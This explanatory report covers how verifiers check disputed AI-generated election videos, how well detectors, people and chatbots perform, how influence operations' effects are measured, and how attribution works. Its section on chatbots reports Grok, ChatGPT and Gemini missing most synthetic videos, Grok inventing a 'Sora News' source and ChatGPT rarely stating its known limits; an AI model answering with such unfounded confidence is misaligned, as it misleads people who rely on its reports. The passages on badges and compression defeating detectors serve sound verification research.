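Careful verifiers start with evidence from outside the video and use detection software last, because the software can at best detect whether AI made the video, not whether the caption is true or the witness is an actor.

In a hypothetical case, a 20-second phone clip seems to show soldiers carrying ballot boxes out of a school on election day, and a minister says AI made it.

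### Evidence from outside the picture

The verifier saves the post, which may soon disappear, and looks for the earliest copy. She takes still frames from the clip and runs them through a reverse image search, which finds similar pictures online. If the same clip appeared three years ago with a caption about another country, the clip is miscaptioned and she can stop checking. Earlier copies are often longer and sharper, and may still carry a label that later ones lost, as happened with the video of Susan Dell dancing. But the oldest copy she finds may not be the original, because search engines don't cover deleted posts or private WhatsApp groups.

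Next she tries to find whoever filmed it. Someone who was really outside the school can usually send the original file, say where they stood and supply other pictures from the same few minutes. She may have to withhold that person's name. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), a report on detection tools, advises against publishing information about who made or shared the material.

More than one person normally films a public event in daylight, which is why reporters could easily confirm the crowd at Kamala Harris's Detroit rally. The verifier must check that the recordings come from different positions, because copies of the same video add no evidence. A lack of other footage is a reason to doubt a video of a riot in a busy square, but hardly a reason to doubt one of a bribe in a closed office.

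To check the location, she compares the school's windows, roofline and gate with satellite and street-level pictures. Shadows help her test the claimed time. If a 3-metre gatepost casts a 4-metre shadow on level ground, the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon, the angle whose tangent is 3 ÷ 4. An astronomical table gives the two times on election day when the sun was at that height over the town, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. The direction of the shadow shows which of the two fits the video. This method is better for ruling out a false time than for finding the true one, because the sun follows almost the same path on two dates each year.

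A matching location is weaker evidence that a video is real than it used to be, because image-to-video software can start from a real photograph and generate events that never happened. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, made 16,056 such clips from the opening frames of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. In such a clip, a school could match the satellite picture even though the soldiers were fictional.

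The verifier then contacts the people shown, or others who were there. Zyon Lewis's denial was useful evidence because he had no obvious reason to protect Talarico. Politicians' denials about themselves are weaker evidence. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, reports that during Ghana's elections a vice-presidential candidate claimed a genuine recording of his own campaign speech was doctored. So the verifier asks for something she can check, such as the official list of ballot boxes that reached the count.

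### Provenance data and watermarks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes a standard for recording a file's history. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record of what made the file and what changed afterwards. It also calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the video, the hash no longer matches.

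A valid provenance record is good evidence about the file but not about the scene it shows. A camera that signs its recordings will also sign a recording of an actor or of a screen playing a synthetic video.

A watermark is part of the picture. Google's SynthID makes changes that are too slight for viewers to notice but that Google's tool can detect, and Google designed it to survive cropping. Finding SynthID is strong evidence that Google's AI produced or edited the material, but its absence doesn't rule out the use of other companies' software. Google told NewsGuard in January 2026 that it had announced verification only for content made with its own AI (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). OpenAI's video generator Sora put a visible logo on its videos, but free tools could remove it.

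The absence of all these marks doesn't prove that a video is genuine or fake, because both kinds usually reach verifiers without them. Many cameras don't write C2PA records, some generators add no watermark, and platforms often discard attached data from uploads. Re-recording a video also removes this data. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a clip of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran that WITNESS's experts received in June 2025. Somebody had filmed it from a monitor playing security-camera footage. Laws that require AI labels may make these marks more common, but people running covert operations are the least likely to comply.

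### How detection models work

Developers train a detector on many genuine and synthetic videos until it can distinguish between them. The detector then gives each new video a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which a video counts as fake.

Some tools for identifying AI-generated video detect faint patterns that generators leave in the fine detail of a picture. Others analyse how the image changes from frame to frame, or reuse what a general image-recognition model has learned. The newest use vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, to assess whether the scene makes sense, and some can explain their results in words.

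Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 detectors on 10,000 clips, about 70% of them synthetic. To imitate reposting, they compressed each clip between one and 20 times with settings measured on services such as Instagram, WhatsApp and X. Each approach had its own weakness:

- WaveRep reads fine detail. Its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.93 on uncompressed clips and close to 0.5 after five rounds of compression, which wipes out the detail it needs.
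- Skyra-RL, a vision-language detector, coped better with compression but not with unfamiliar material. Its AUC fell from 0.74 on an older test to 0.63 on the new clips before anyone compressed them.
- D3 follows changes between frames and stayed near 0.69 throughout. At its normal setting, however, it called 44% of genuine videos fake. Ordinary camera flaws, such as a lens hunting for focus, raised its false alarm rate by 39 percentage points.

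That last weakness matters for bystanders' footage, which is full of such flaws.

Liang and colleagues found an even steeper fall with models specially trained to detect AI video. The models caught an average of 46.0% of clean synthetic crisis clips, but 1.4% after the clips were compressed, reduced in resolution and frame rate, and given a news badge. Adding just the badge to compressed clips reduced the share caught from 29.9% to 14.0%. Matryoshka puts news logos on its videos to impress people, but the logos might also help the videos evade detection software. Nobody has tested this on the network's own clips, many of which combine real pictures with a cloned voice that an image-only detector would miss anyway.

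### Accuracy on videos that really circulated

The tests above imitate sharing, whereas *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 173 political videos that had actually spread on social media between 2018 and September 2025, with labels backed by journalists or fact-checkers. The best academic detector had an AUC of 0.74. Of three commercial tools, the most accurate was right about 77.3% of the videos it accepted. Most of the collection was fake, so calling every video fake would have been right 81.5% of the time.

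Results were similar on an earlier collection of material from 2024. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) reports that the AUC of open-source video detectors was 50% lower on this material than on previous tests. Commercial tools did better but still did not match human forensic analysts.

Lin and colleagues also found that extra compression made little difference to most detectors, which seems to contradict the newer work. This is probably because their videos had already been through social media. Liu and colleagues' scores also stopped falling after about five rounds.

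Newer generators have made AI-generated video harder to detect. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested nine detectors trained on older face-swap videos. The test clips showed one person speaking, as in an official statement or an interview. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.70, and several did no better than chance.

A detector this weak can still be useful if it rarely flags genuine footage. Liu and colleagues measured the share of fakes each detector caught when it wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine videos. WaveRep did best, catching 14%. If a verifier ran it on 300 disputed clips, 200 synthetic and 100 genuine, it would flag 28 fakes and one genuine clip, so a flagged clip would almost certainly be synthetic. Of the 271 clips it didn't flag, 172 would be fake. An unflagged clip would therefore still be 63% likely to be synthetic, barely less than the 67% before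 the test, so passing is only weak evidence that a clip is genuine.

Even this is optimistic in practice, because someone has to set the right threshold for the kind of video being checked. Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary users have no reliable way to do this.

### Can people tell?

People do somewhat better than chance at recognising some kinds of AI-generated video, and no better than chance on the rest. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found that 87 viewers recognised 79% of clips animated by software from a still picture as AI-generated, but only 43% of those made from a written description. The table compares these results with those from the other tests.

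| Test | Material | Correct on synthetic clips | Correct on genuine clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | One person speaking, no sound | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis events | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | History, film and nature | 43% to 79% | 64% |
| Liu and colleagues | 22 varied clips | 44.5% | 66.9% |

Viewers in these tests failed to recognise between a quarter and slightly more than a third of genuine clips as genuine. They knew that some clips were synthetic, which probably made them more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed, but commenters who have just heard that a video might be AI are in much the same position. In Liu and colleagues' test, 13 AI specialists did no better than 212 undergraduates, though the test used few specialists and few clips.

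In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 973 American adults to judge whether videos of everyday scenes were AI-generated. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, and their average certainty was close to that, at 64%. However, they overestimated how they ranked against other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were more certain than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the videos. The study can't show that overconfidence made people more willing to share, but it suggests that overconfident people are overrepresented among those who pass a clip on.

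### "Is this real?"

In January 2026, NewsGuard tested whether three chatbots could identify AI-generated videos. Chomnalez and Marchl used Sora to make 20 videos about false news stories, removed the logos, and asked each chatbot about each video twice, once with "is this real" and once with "is this AI-generated". Grok failed to identify the videos as synthetic in 95% of the tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. These figures include refusals to answer. With the logo left on, Grok failed in 30% of tests, ChatGPT in 7.5% and Gemini in none. Grok attributed one logo to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

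OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but the chatbot mentioned this limit in only 2.5% of tests. NewsGuard used no genuine videos, so its figures don't show how often the chatbots would call real footage fake, as Grok did with Netanyahu's. The companies have since released newer models.

Lin and colleagues got much better results from chatbots. GPT-5 reached an AUC of 0.85 on the political videos, higher than any of the specialised detectors, though its accuracy at the normal setting was only 68.8%. The results were probably better because fact-checkers had already written about those videos, and a chatbot that searches the web can find what they wrote. Full Fact logged 39 major chatbot errors in five months and noticed that some models gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles.

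A chatbot is reasonably good at finding a check someone else has done but poor at doing its own. It is therefore little help in the first hours after a video appears, as with the accusation against Talarico.

### WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

Local newsrooms rarely employ a forensic analyst. Since March 2023, journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups have been able to send suspicious files to WITNESS, which passes them to specialists in media forensics. The pilot drew on about 40 experts from universities and companies, according to the investigative journalism network GIJN.

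WITNESS told Meta's Oversight Board in May 2026 that about a third of the cases its partners send turn out to be authentic media that politicians or confused viewers had called AI-generated. This is not an estimate for disputed videos in general, because partners choose what to send and most of the cases are not video. According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, 64% of cases in the first two years were audio, 31% were video and 5% were images. By region, 30% came from Africa, 28% each from Asia and Europe, and 14% from Latin America.

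Advanced detection tools failed or gave unreliable results in 36% of those cases, typically because the file was heavily compressed or the training data lacked similar material. In 33%, the experts turned to other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing related accounts. One team checked a recording attributed to the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure by generating an AI copy of his voice and comparing the two.

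People also correct the software's mistakes. In a Georgian court case against protesters, a tool flagged a video as AI-generated. The experts found that it had reacted to blurred areas and a red circle that someone had added to point out a detail.

WITNESS explains the experts' findings in plain language, including the reasons for doubt, such as poor sound or tools that disagree. Anlen and Wojciak discourage the labels "real" and "fake" because they suggest false confidence and because AI-generated material isn't always deceptive. Some experts decline files that are too poor to analyse. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* promises "timely" analysis but gives no turnaround time.

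### What a platform has to decide

After a verifier establishes what a video is, the platform must decide what to do with it. On 4 November 2025, a political Facebook page in Hungary posted an eight-second video that appeared to show the opposition leader Péter Magyar raging about automated campaign calls. It had more than 100,000 views, and 209 users reported it. An automated system reviewed one of the reports and found no violation. No fact-checker had rated the video. The case then went to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and set out these facts in *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026).

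Nobody involved seriously disputed that the video was synthetic. Meta had to decide whether to remove it and, if not, whether to label it. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) explains that the company removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, and that this video did neither. Meta decided against a label because the video seemed comic and appeared "well in advance" of the April election.

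The joke defence has some support, since more than 1,400 of the roughly 3,000 reactions were laughing faces. But people also laugh at a politician they believe has really lost his temper, and the caption linked the clip to a real interview that Magyar had walked out of. The argument from timing is weaker because the post was still online when voters went to the polls, so the November decision needed review in the spring. The European fact-checkers' network EFCSN (2026) wants a label whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public, instead of only when the risk is "particularly high".

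The Board took the case in April 2026, after Magyar's party had won, and dropped it on 12 May without ruling because the user had deleted the post. An earlier decision, on a manipulated protest video that spread in the Philippines, suggests how the Board might have reasoned. The Board agreed that Meta could leave that video up but said it should have carried a "High-Risk" label, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. Fact-checkers never reviewed the video, although it was in their queue.

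A label would not have settled every dispute. Before the same Hungarian election, the governing party Fidesz posted a video of a girl mourning a father supposedly sent to fight in Ukraine. Fidesz acknowledged in the caption that this might be an AI video, "but war is truly horrific!"

### When the honest answer is "inconclusive"

In 2025, WITNESS's experts examined a clip that appeared to show the Russian negotiator Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks with Ukraine. The resolution was too low for their models to produce a conclusive result. A supporter of Medinsky could mislead people by accurately reporting that experts had failed to confirm the video, and an opponent could do the same by reporting that they had failed to find it fake.

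An inconclusive test neither strengthens nor weakens the other evidence. If witnesses and location had made the verifier 80% sure that the ballot-box clip was genuine, and her detector can't analyse the file, she should still be 80% sure. Readers tend to take an inconclusive result to mean something closer to "fifty-fifty", which helps whichever side had the weaker case.

Confirming that a video is genuine is harder than showing that it is synthetic, because one clear trace of generation can establish that AI made it, but no single test can rule that out. A detector that finds no trace may have missed one, and a video made without AI may still show an actor or an impersonator. When a recording seemed to show a Georgian cleric withdrawing his support for protesters, fact-checkers therefore asked WITNESS both whether AI had made it and whether the speaker was the cleric.

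Verifiers can make selective quotation harder by reporting each finding separately. In the invented case, the verifier might write that the building is the school, that the shadows fit election morning, that two neighbours saw the soldiers, and that the copy is too compressed to determine with software whether anyone altered it. She can add that the original file would probably settle the last point, which gives the minister's opponents a good reason to produce it if they have it.

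## Effects on attention, belief and votes

Establishing that a video is fake does not show whether it changed anyone's mind. View counts don't show this either, since people can watch a video without believing it or changing their vote, but news reports often use them to suggest that a video had an effect.

The fake accusation against James Talarico drew roughly 857,000 displayed views in a day but almost certainly reached fewer real people. Some of those people then posted about the accusation, which gave it a share of the conversation about Talarico. Some may have believed it, and a few may have voted differently or stayed at home. Displayed views, real people reached, share of the conversation, and changed beliefs or votes are separate outcomes, and a fake can achieve one without the next. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence* similarly separates effort,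 exposure and effect. It uses "estimating" rather than "measuring" because the available data are so limited.

### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) measured how much of the conversation Storm-1516's stories took up. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the operation released 11 false stories in which Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife, Olena Zelenska, bought luxuries such as yachts, a French vineyard and a Bugatti. The stories implied that Western aid had paid for these purchases.

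The stories were unusually easy to count because they contained distinctive words. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill explains that nobody was using the word "Cartier" about Zelenskyy before the Russians did, and that nobody could discuss the jewellery story without it. The researchers could therefore use daily counts from a monitoring service instead of collecting millions of posts from X, which now makes such collection difficult. The service counted the posts that named Zelenskyy or his wife, and how many of those also contained a story's keywords. If 500,000 posts named either of them in one week and 38,000 of those included "Cartier", the story's share was 7.6%.

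For each story, they compared the four weeks before its release with the week that began on the release date and the four weeks after that. This gave 99 observations, nine for each story, to which they fitted the equation

share of story i in week t = aᵢ + B₀Week0 + B₁Week1 + B₂Week2 + B₃Week3 + B₄Week4 + error

Here aᵢ is the story's average share before its release. Week0 is 1 in the release week and 0 in every other week, so B₀ measures how far the share rose above aᵢ that week. The other terms do the same for later weeks.

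They repeated the analysis for worldwide Google searches and for posts accusing Zelenskyy of corruption, whatever the wording. The table gives the level before release and the change in percentage points afterwards. A dagger marks changes that chance alone would rarely produce (p < 0.05).

| | Before | Release week | 1 week later | 2 weeks later | 3 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
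| X posts with the story's keywords | 0.0% | +7.6† | +0.9† | +1.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| X posts implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8† | −0.6 | −0.6 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Google searches with the keywords | 0.1% | +5.3† | +2.5† | +0.8† | +0.4 | +0.3 |

Linvill quotes the first figure in the top row as "about 8%", a share he says "any marketing company would be proud of". The average is based on only 11 stories, so its true value could plausibly lie between 4% and 11%. A few stories reached 20%. People posted about Zelenskyy roughly 75,000 times a day over the period, so 7.6% of an average week's posts would be about 40,000.

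The middle row shows that the share of posts implying corruption rose from about 10% to 17%. It would have stayed near 10% if the stories had merely replaced other accusations. The researchers measured this share by having a language model, GPT-4o mini, sort a random sample of 40,000 posts by whether they supported the corruption story, debunked it or did neither. The model's labels matched human ones for 73% of a test set of 299 posts. Human coders agreed with 87% of the model's labels for posts implying corruption, but it found only 58% of the posts that they had put in that category. Many of its mistakes concerned posts that made sense only with a picture or an earlier message, which it did not have.

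The increase lasted a week. The 11 stories raised the corruption share by an average of about one percentage point over all 78 weeks. Warren and Linvill's team compare the campaign to a medicine that works only while the doses continue.

Fact-checks appeared for nearly every story, often quickly, but posts on X supporting the corruption theme outnumbered those debunking it by more than 27 to one. Few people on X repeated the corrections, though many more may have read them.

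### Limits of the before-and-after comparison

The keyword result is hard to attribute to other causes, because Zelenskyy had no other connection with Cartier. The corruption result is less certain, because Storm-1516 chose its release dates and may have preferred weeks when politicians were already arguing about aid to Ukraine. In that case, accusations of corruption might have risen anyway. The corruption share also jumped in several weeks without a new story.

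A share also depends on the total number of posts. About 15,000 posts mentioned Zelenskyy on the quietest day of the study, and about 570,000 on the busiest. The same 8,000 posts would make up 7.6% of the total in a week when every day was as quiet as the quietest, but 1.5% in an average week. A high percentage may therefore partly reflect a slow news week.

Fake accounts could have inflated the counts on X. When Warren and colleagues removed the 20% of accounts with the fewest followers, the results stayed the same or grew. That would remove many cheap bots, but not stolen accounts with real followers or influencers paid by the operation. The Google figures are better evidence of public interest because bots on X are unlikely to search Google. But Google Trends reports relative scores, not the number of people who searched, and someone who looks up "Zelenskyy Bugatti" may doubt the story.

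The researchers also suggest that, if the operation's other stories did equally well, it influenced 7 to 10% of the discussion of its targets throughout the 18 months. That looks too high for any one target. Storm-1516 released 21 stories about Zelenskyy and his wife in those 78 weeks. If each added 7.6 percentage points in its first week and 0.9 in the next, they would account for an average of 2.3% of posts about the couple (21 × 8.5 ÷ 78). Reaching 7% would require a new story about the same target nearly every week.

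The study's design cannot show whether anyone came to believe that Zelenskyy was corrupt. The researchers argue that the operation may have an effect even if people don't believe its stories, because politicians watch what their supporters discuss. They give the example of Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman who linked to the yacht story while arguing against funding Ukraine. Greene already opposed the aid, so the example shows a politician using a false story rather than changing her position because of one.

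### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The best study of beliefs and votes concerns an earlier operation. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter accounts. The polling company YouGov asked about their politics in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from the eight months before the vote, sent or retweeted by accounts these people followed. They used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to count the Russian posts in each person's timeline, and compared that number with changes in the person's views.

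A small share of the study's participants received most of the Russian campaign's posts. Eady and colleagues estimate its potential reach at 32 million Americans, who had at least one of its posts in their timelines. But 1% of the participants, about 15 people, received 70% of the posts, and 10% received 98%. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the election campaign, participants received an average of four Russian posts a day, though the typical participant received none. They received an average of 106 posts a day from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

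People with more Russian posts in their timelines did not move towards Trump's positions on the issues or come to see the candidates as further apart. The associations averaged about 0.05 standard deviations. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out effects above 0.2 standard deviations, but not smaller ones.

The study found no link with voting either. The researchers estimated that Trump's vote was 0.18 percentage points lower than it would have been without the Russian posts, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. These figures apply only to Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults. If 0.78% of them had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the margin among all voters would have moved by about 0.33 points (0.78 × 2 × 0.21), assuming Twitter users voted as often as everyone else. That is less than half of Trump's 0.77-point margin in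 Wisconsin.

The researchers could not randomly assign Russian propaganda to voters during an election, so they cannot fully separate its influence from people's choice of whom to follow. They knew which posts were available in a person's timeline but not which ones the person read. Their results also depend heavily on the few people who received the most propaganda. They did not analyse pictures or videos separately, and they did not study other platforms such as Facebook.

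An earlier survey of Twitter users in late 2017 similarly found no substantial effect on six political attitudes and behaviours among people who had interacted with the agency's accounts, according to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*. Those people were already polarised, which may have left little room for change.

Warren and colleagues think that comparing exposed and unexposed people could miss much of an operation's influence. If a false story spreads widely, people who never saw the original post will hear a retelling from friends but still be counted as unexposed. The two groups will then look alike even if both have changed. This is a reasonable objection, though Eady and colleagues did count posts that arrived through ordinary users' retweets, which made up 75 to 80% of exposures by election day. The objection also only explains how a larger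 effect could have gone unnoticed, and isn't evidence that there was one.

### What fake comments do to readers

Experiments can test belief more directly because the researcher decides who sees what. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, tested pro-Russian astroturfing comments on 2,353 people. Participants saw invented Facebook previews of news stories about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in Britain, interference in the 2016 US election, and the use of poison gas in Syria. Each preview had two comments that doubted Russian or Syrian responsibility. The comments shifted participants' opinions and made them less certain.

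The researchers also tried three kinds of advance warning. One told people that someone might try to manipulate them, another refuted arguments similar to those in the comments, and the third refuted the comments' exact arguments. Euromaidan Press' *Pro-Kremlin disinformation is often able to influence people's opinions, research shows* reports that only the exact refutation helped, and that its protection had vanished after two weeks. A government can prepare such a refutation for a recurring claim, but can hardly prepare one for a surprise accusation against a candidate.

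In a related experiment, Zerback and Töpfl measured what readers thought other people believed, which is what astroturfing mainly tries to distort. The University of Passau's *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions* reports that a few comments were enough to bias that impression. Again, only the exact refutation gave any protection, and only briefly.

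In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) measured the effects of comments by advertising posts from the racial justice organisation Color of Change to about one million Facebook users. The posts had no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Real users had written the comments in an earlier phase, so this wasn't astroturfing, but readers would have no way to tell two paid comments from two sincere ones.

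Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43%, and clicks on the link by 15%, compared with no comments. Supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, opposing comments made attitudes to the organisation and its issues less progressive and cut donations to it by 7.2%, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. An operator who wants to damage a cause may therefore achieve more with two hostile comments under the cause's posts than with two admiring comments under the operator's own, though the hostile comments may also increase activity on the cause's posts.

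The effect on a whole audience is probably far smaller than the effect on those who read the comments. Facebook users had to expand the post to read the comments, and only about three in 1,000 did, whereas the survey showed the comments to people who were paid to look at them. Advertisements attract little interest, however, so a larger share of viewers may read the comments under a shocking video. In the same research, 86% of American adults surveyed said they read comments at least sometimes.

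Other attempts to influence users on real platforms have had mixed results. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that looked like people or bots. The awards did not make recipients more active, and could make them less active when they came from a bot that said it had chosen the recipient by lottery. But the awards prompted users to talk to one another directly, and the researchers caution that bots that can hold a conversation might have more influence.

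*Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* compared people who had interacted with bots during Extinction Rebellion's climate protests with similar people who had not. Supporters and neutral users wrote more negatively after interacting with bots, but opponents' tone did not change. Users did not become less active. The study was observational, so the bots may instead have targeted arguments that were already becoming more negative.

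### Is alarm part of the damage?

Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's Twitter campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Many people concluded that Russia had decided the 2016 election, which gave them a reason to distrust elections in general. On this view, headlines that treat every fake as a threat to democracy help the operators by spreading that distrust. Matryoshka sends its own fakes to journalists, which suggests that at least one operation welcomes the attention.

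People can also exaggerate an operation to dismiss their opponents. In October 2026, after Ukraine struck Russian data centres, viral posts claimed that bot activity supporting Germany's far-right AfD party had collapsed. Lead Stories' *FAKE Chart Shows Future AfD Bot Activity Drop* (2026) found that a chart offered as proof used made-up data and included future dates. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined this claim and similar ones about Reform UK and Trump's MAGA movement, and found no notable decline. Anyone who believed the chart would have concluded that much of the AfD's online support was Russian. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* describes users doing this on a smaller scale, by dismissing accounts with opposing views as bots.

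Warren and colleagues accept that exaggeration can help the operators, but they think critics have looked for the wrong kind of influence. An operation may achieve its purpose by making corruption a regular part of the discussion of Ukraine, even if it changes no one's mind. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI accounts could create a false consensus that people then adopt as the norm, and that general trust will fall once people realise how much of what they read may be synthetic. If so, warnings about swarms would also reduce trust by making people more aware of synthetic content.

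The evidence for a shift in attention is good, at least for these stories on X. Attention may plausibly affect policy, but the support for this is general research about legislators and examples such as Greene. The claim about general trust has the least direct support, although the liar's dividend experiments show that people can exploit doubt once it exists. If an operation counts as successful whether people believe it, merely discuss it or read journalists' exposure of it, no result could count as failure. Researchers therefore need to say beforehand which outcome they expect and how large it should be.

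### The 2026 midterms

Early assessments of the midterms describe the political mood but do not show whether fake videos changed anyone's vote. Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful online content, published *After the Vote* three weeks after polling day. The report found that the election results heightened tensions within political communities but did not spur disruptive activity.

In official statements, "interference" and "influence" mean different things. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats who had seen an intelligence assessment said no country was trying to hack election systems or tamper with votes, but one of them, Jim Himes, described "a pretty robust influence environment". *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports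 that US intelligence agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in that election, though Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns. This finding does not establish how many votes, if any, propaganda changed.

Lisa Kaplan, the founder of Alethea, told NPR that fakes released late in a campaign are meant less to change people's views than to stir up anger or fear that affects turnout. Eady and colleagues included abstention in one of their measures for 2016 and found no link between that measure and exposure. No published study has tested Kaplan's idea on the 2026 videos.

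No study has measured whether Talarico lost votes because of the video, and an ordinary poll could not detect such a small effect. Suppose, generously, that the video reached 100,000 of eight million Texas voters and changed the votes of 1% of them. That would be 1,000 votes, or about 0.01% of the total, while a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of around three percentage points. A study as large as the 2016 study would include about 19 people who had seen the video, and most likely none who had changed their vote because of it.

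There is no comparable study of fake comments under political videos, or of whether an AI-generated witness persuades more voters than a paid actor. Researchers have also studied corrections more than the harm itself. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* (Arcos, Gertrudix and colleagues, 2022) reviewed work published from 2014 to early 2021 and found 12 studies of whether fact-checking works but only five on the effects of disinformation and misinformation together. Platforms could help because they know which accounts were shown a video. If they let researchers survey consenting users who were shown it, alongside similar users who were not, the comparison could include enough exposed voters to detect a modest effect.

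## Attribution, removal and the law

Attribution means deciding, with a stated degree of confidence, who is behind an operation. It usually combines findings about where the accounts were run from, who ran them, and who paid or instructed the operators. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that some accounts were run from China. If that is right, they are 80% sure that a particular company ran them, and if that is also right, 70% sure that a government hired the company. They should then be only about 50% sure that all three findings are right (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Headlines that blame "China" seldom make clear which of these findings they rest on.

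### What each kind of evidence can establish

Technical traces, such as IP addresses, login patterns and device details, are often the best evidence of location, and usually only the platform can see them. Twitter could be convinced by these traces that a network operated from China but still not know who ran it or whether the government directed it, according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026). DiResta analysed such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Operators can also disguise their location with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country.

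Shared infrastructure can help investigators trace a network of sites to a company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 fake news sites that were registered from France within ten weeks and hosted together. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The articles tended to favour the Congolese government, but Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned them and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

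Repeated behaviour connects a new operation to an older one, as when Linvill recognised the accounts that shared the Talarico videos, but it doesn't identify anyone by itself. Language errors are similarly limited as evidence. The website of the International Burke Institute, the invented think tank, called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reasonably treats this as a sign of machine translation from a Slavic language, but many speakers of Slavic languages have no connection to the Russian government.

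Payment records are better evidence of who was behind an operation because they show who funded it, but they do not show that everyone who was paid knew the source of the money. In September 2024, US prosecutors alleged that employees of the Russian broadcaster RT had sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that hired American commentators. The prosecutors said that some of the commentators had been deceived.

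Leaked documents can reveal plans that public posts don't. A Lawfare discussion describes papers from the Chinese company GoLaxy about a "Smart Propaganda System" that builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Such papers are good evidence of what a company wanted to sell, but companies can exaggerate in sales material. Anthropic found a similar problem in the records of a Turkish firm's election-manipulation platform for Malaysia. The platform's dashboard attributed millions of interactions for one official to fake accounts, but the figures came from the firm's own software and nobody outside could verify them.

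Intercepted communications and informants may identify who ordered a campaign, but governments rarely publish such evidence. The public then has to judge the attribution by the track record of the agency that made it.

Identifying the workers may not identify the operator either. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes an October 2026 OpenAI report on a Russian operation that had set up a research centre in Latin America. Its local recruits apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. A few real people in Israel may have represented another organisation, the Burke Institute, at conferences, but OpenAI said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the institute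 disputed press coverage of the findings but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

### How sure is "very likely"?

US intelligence analysts use a published scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. They separately report their confidence in a judgement, based on the quality of their sources and reasoning. In January 2017, the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

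Researchers and companies use the same words to describe their confidence in an attribution, usually without saying what probabilities they mean. Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026), in *A New Brood*, call it "very likely" that a network of AI-assisted X accounts originated in China, based on the accounts' coordinated messages and the structure of their posts. OpenAI used the same phrase for the Russian origin of the Burke Institute's promoters, whose prompts it could access. The researchers and OpenAI may be equally certain, but they relied on different evidence.

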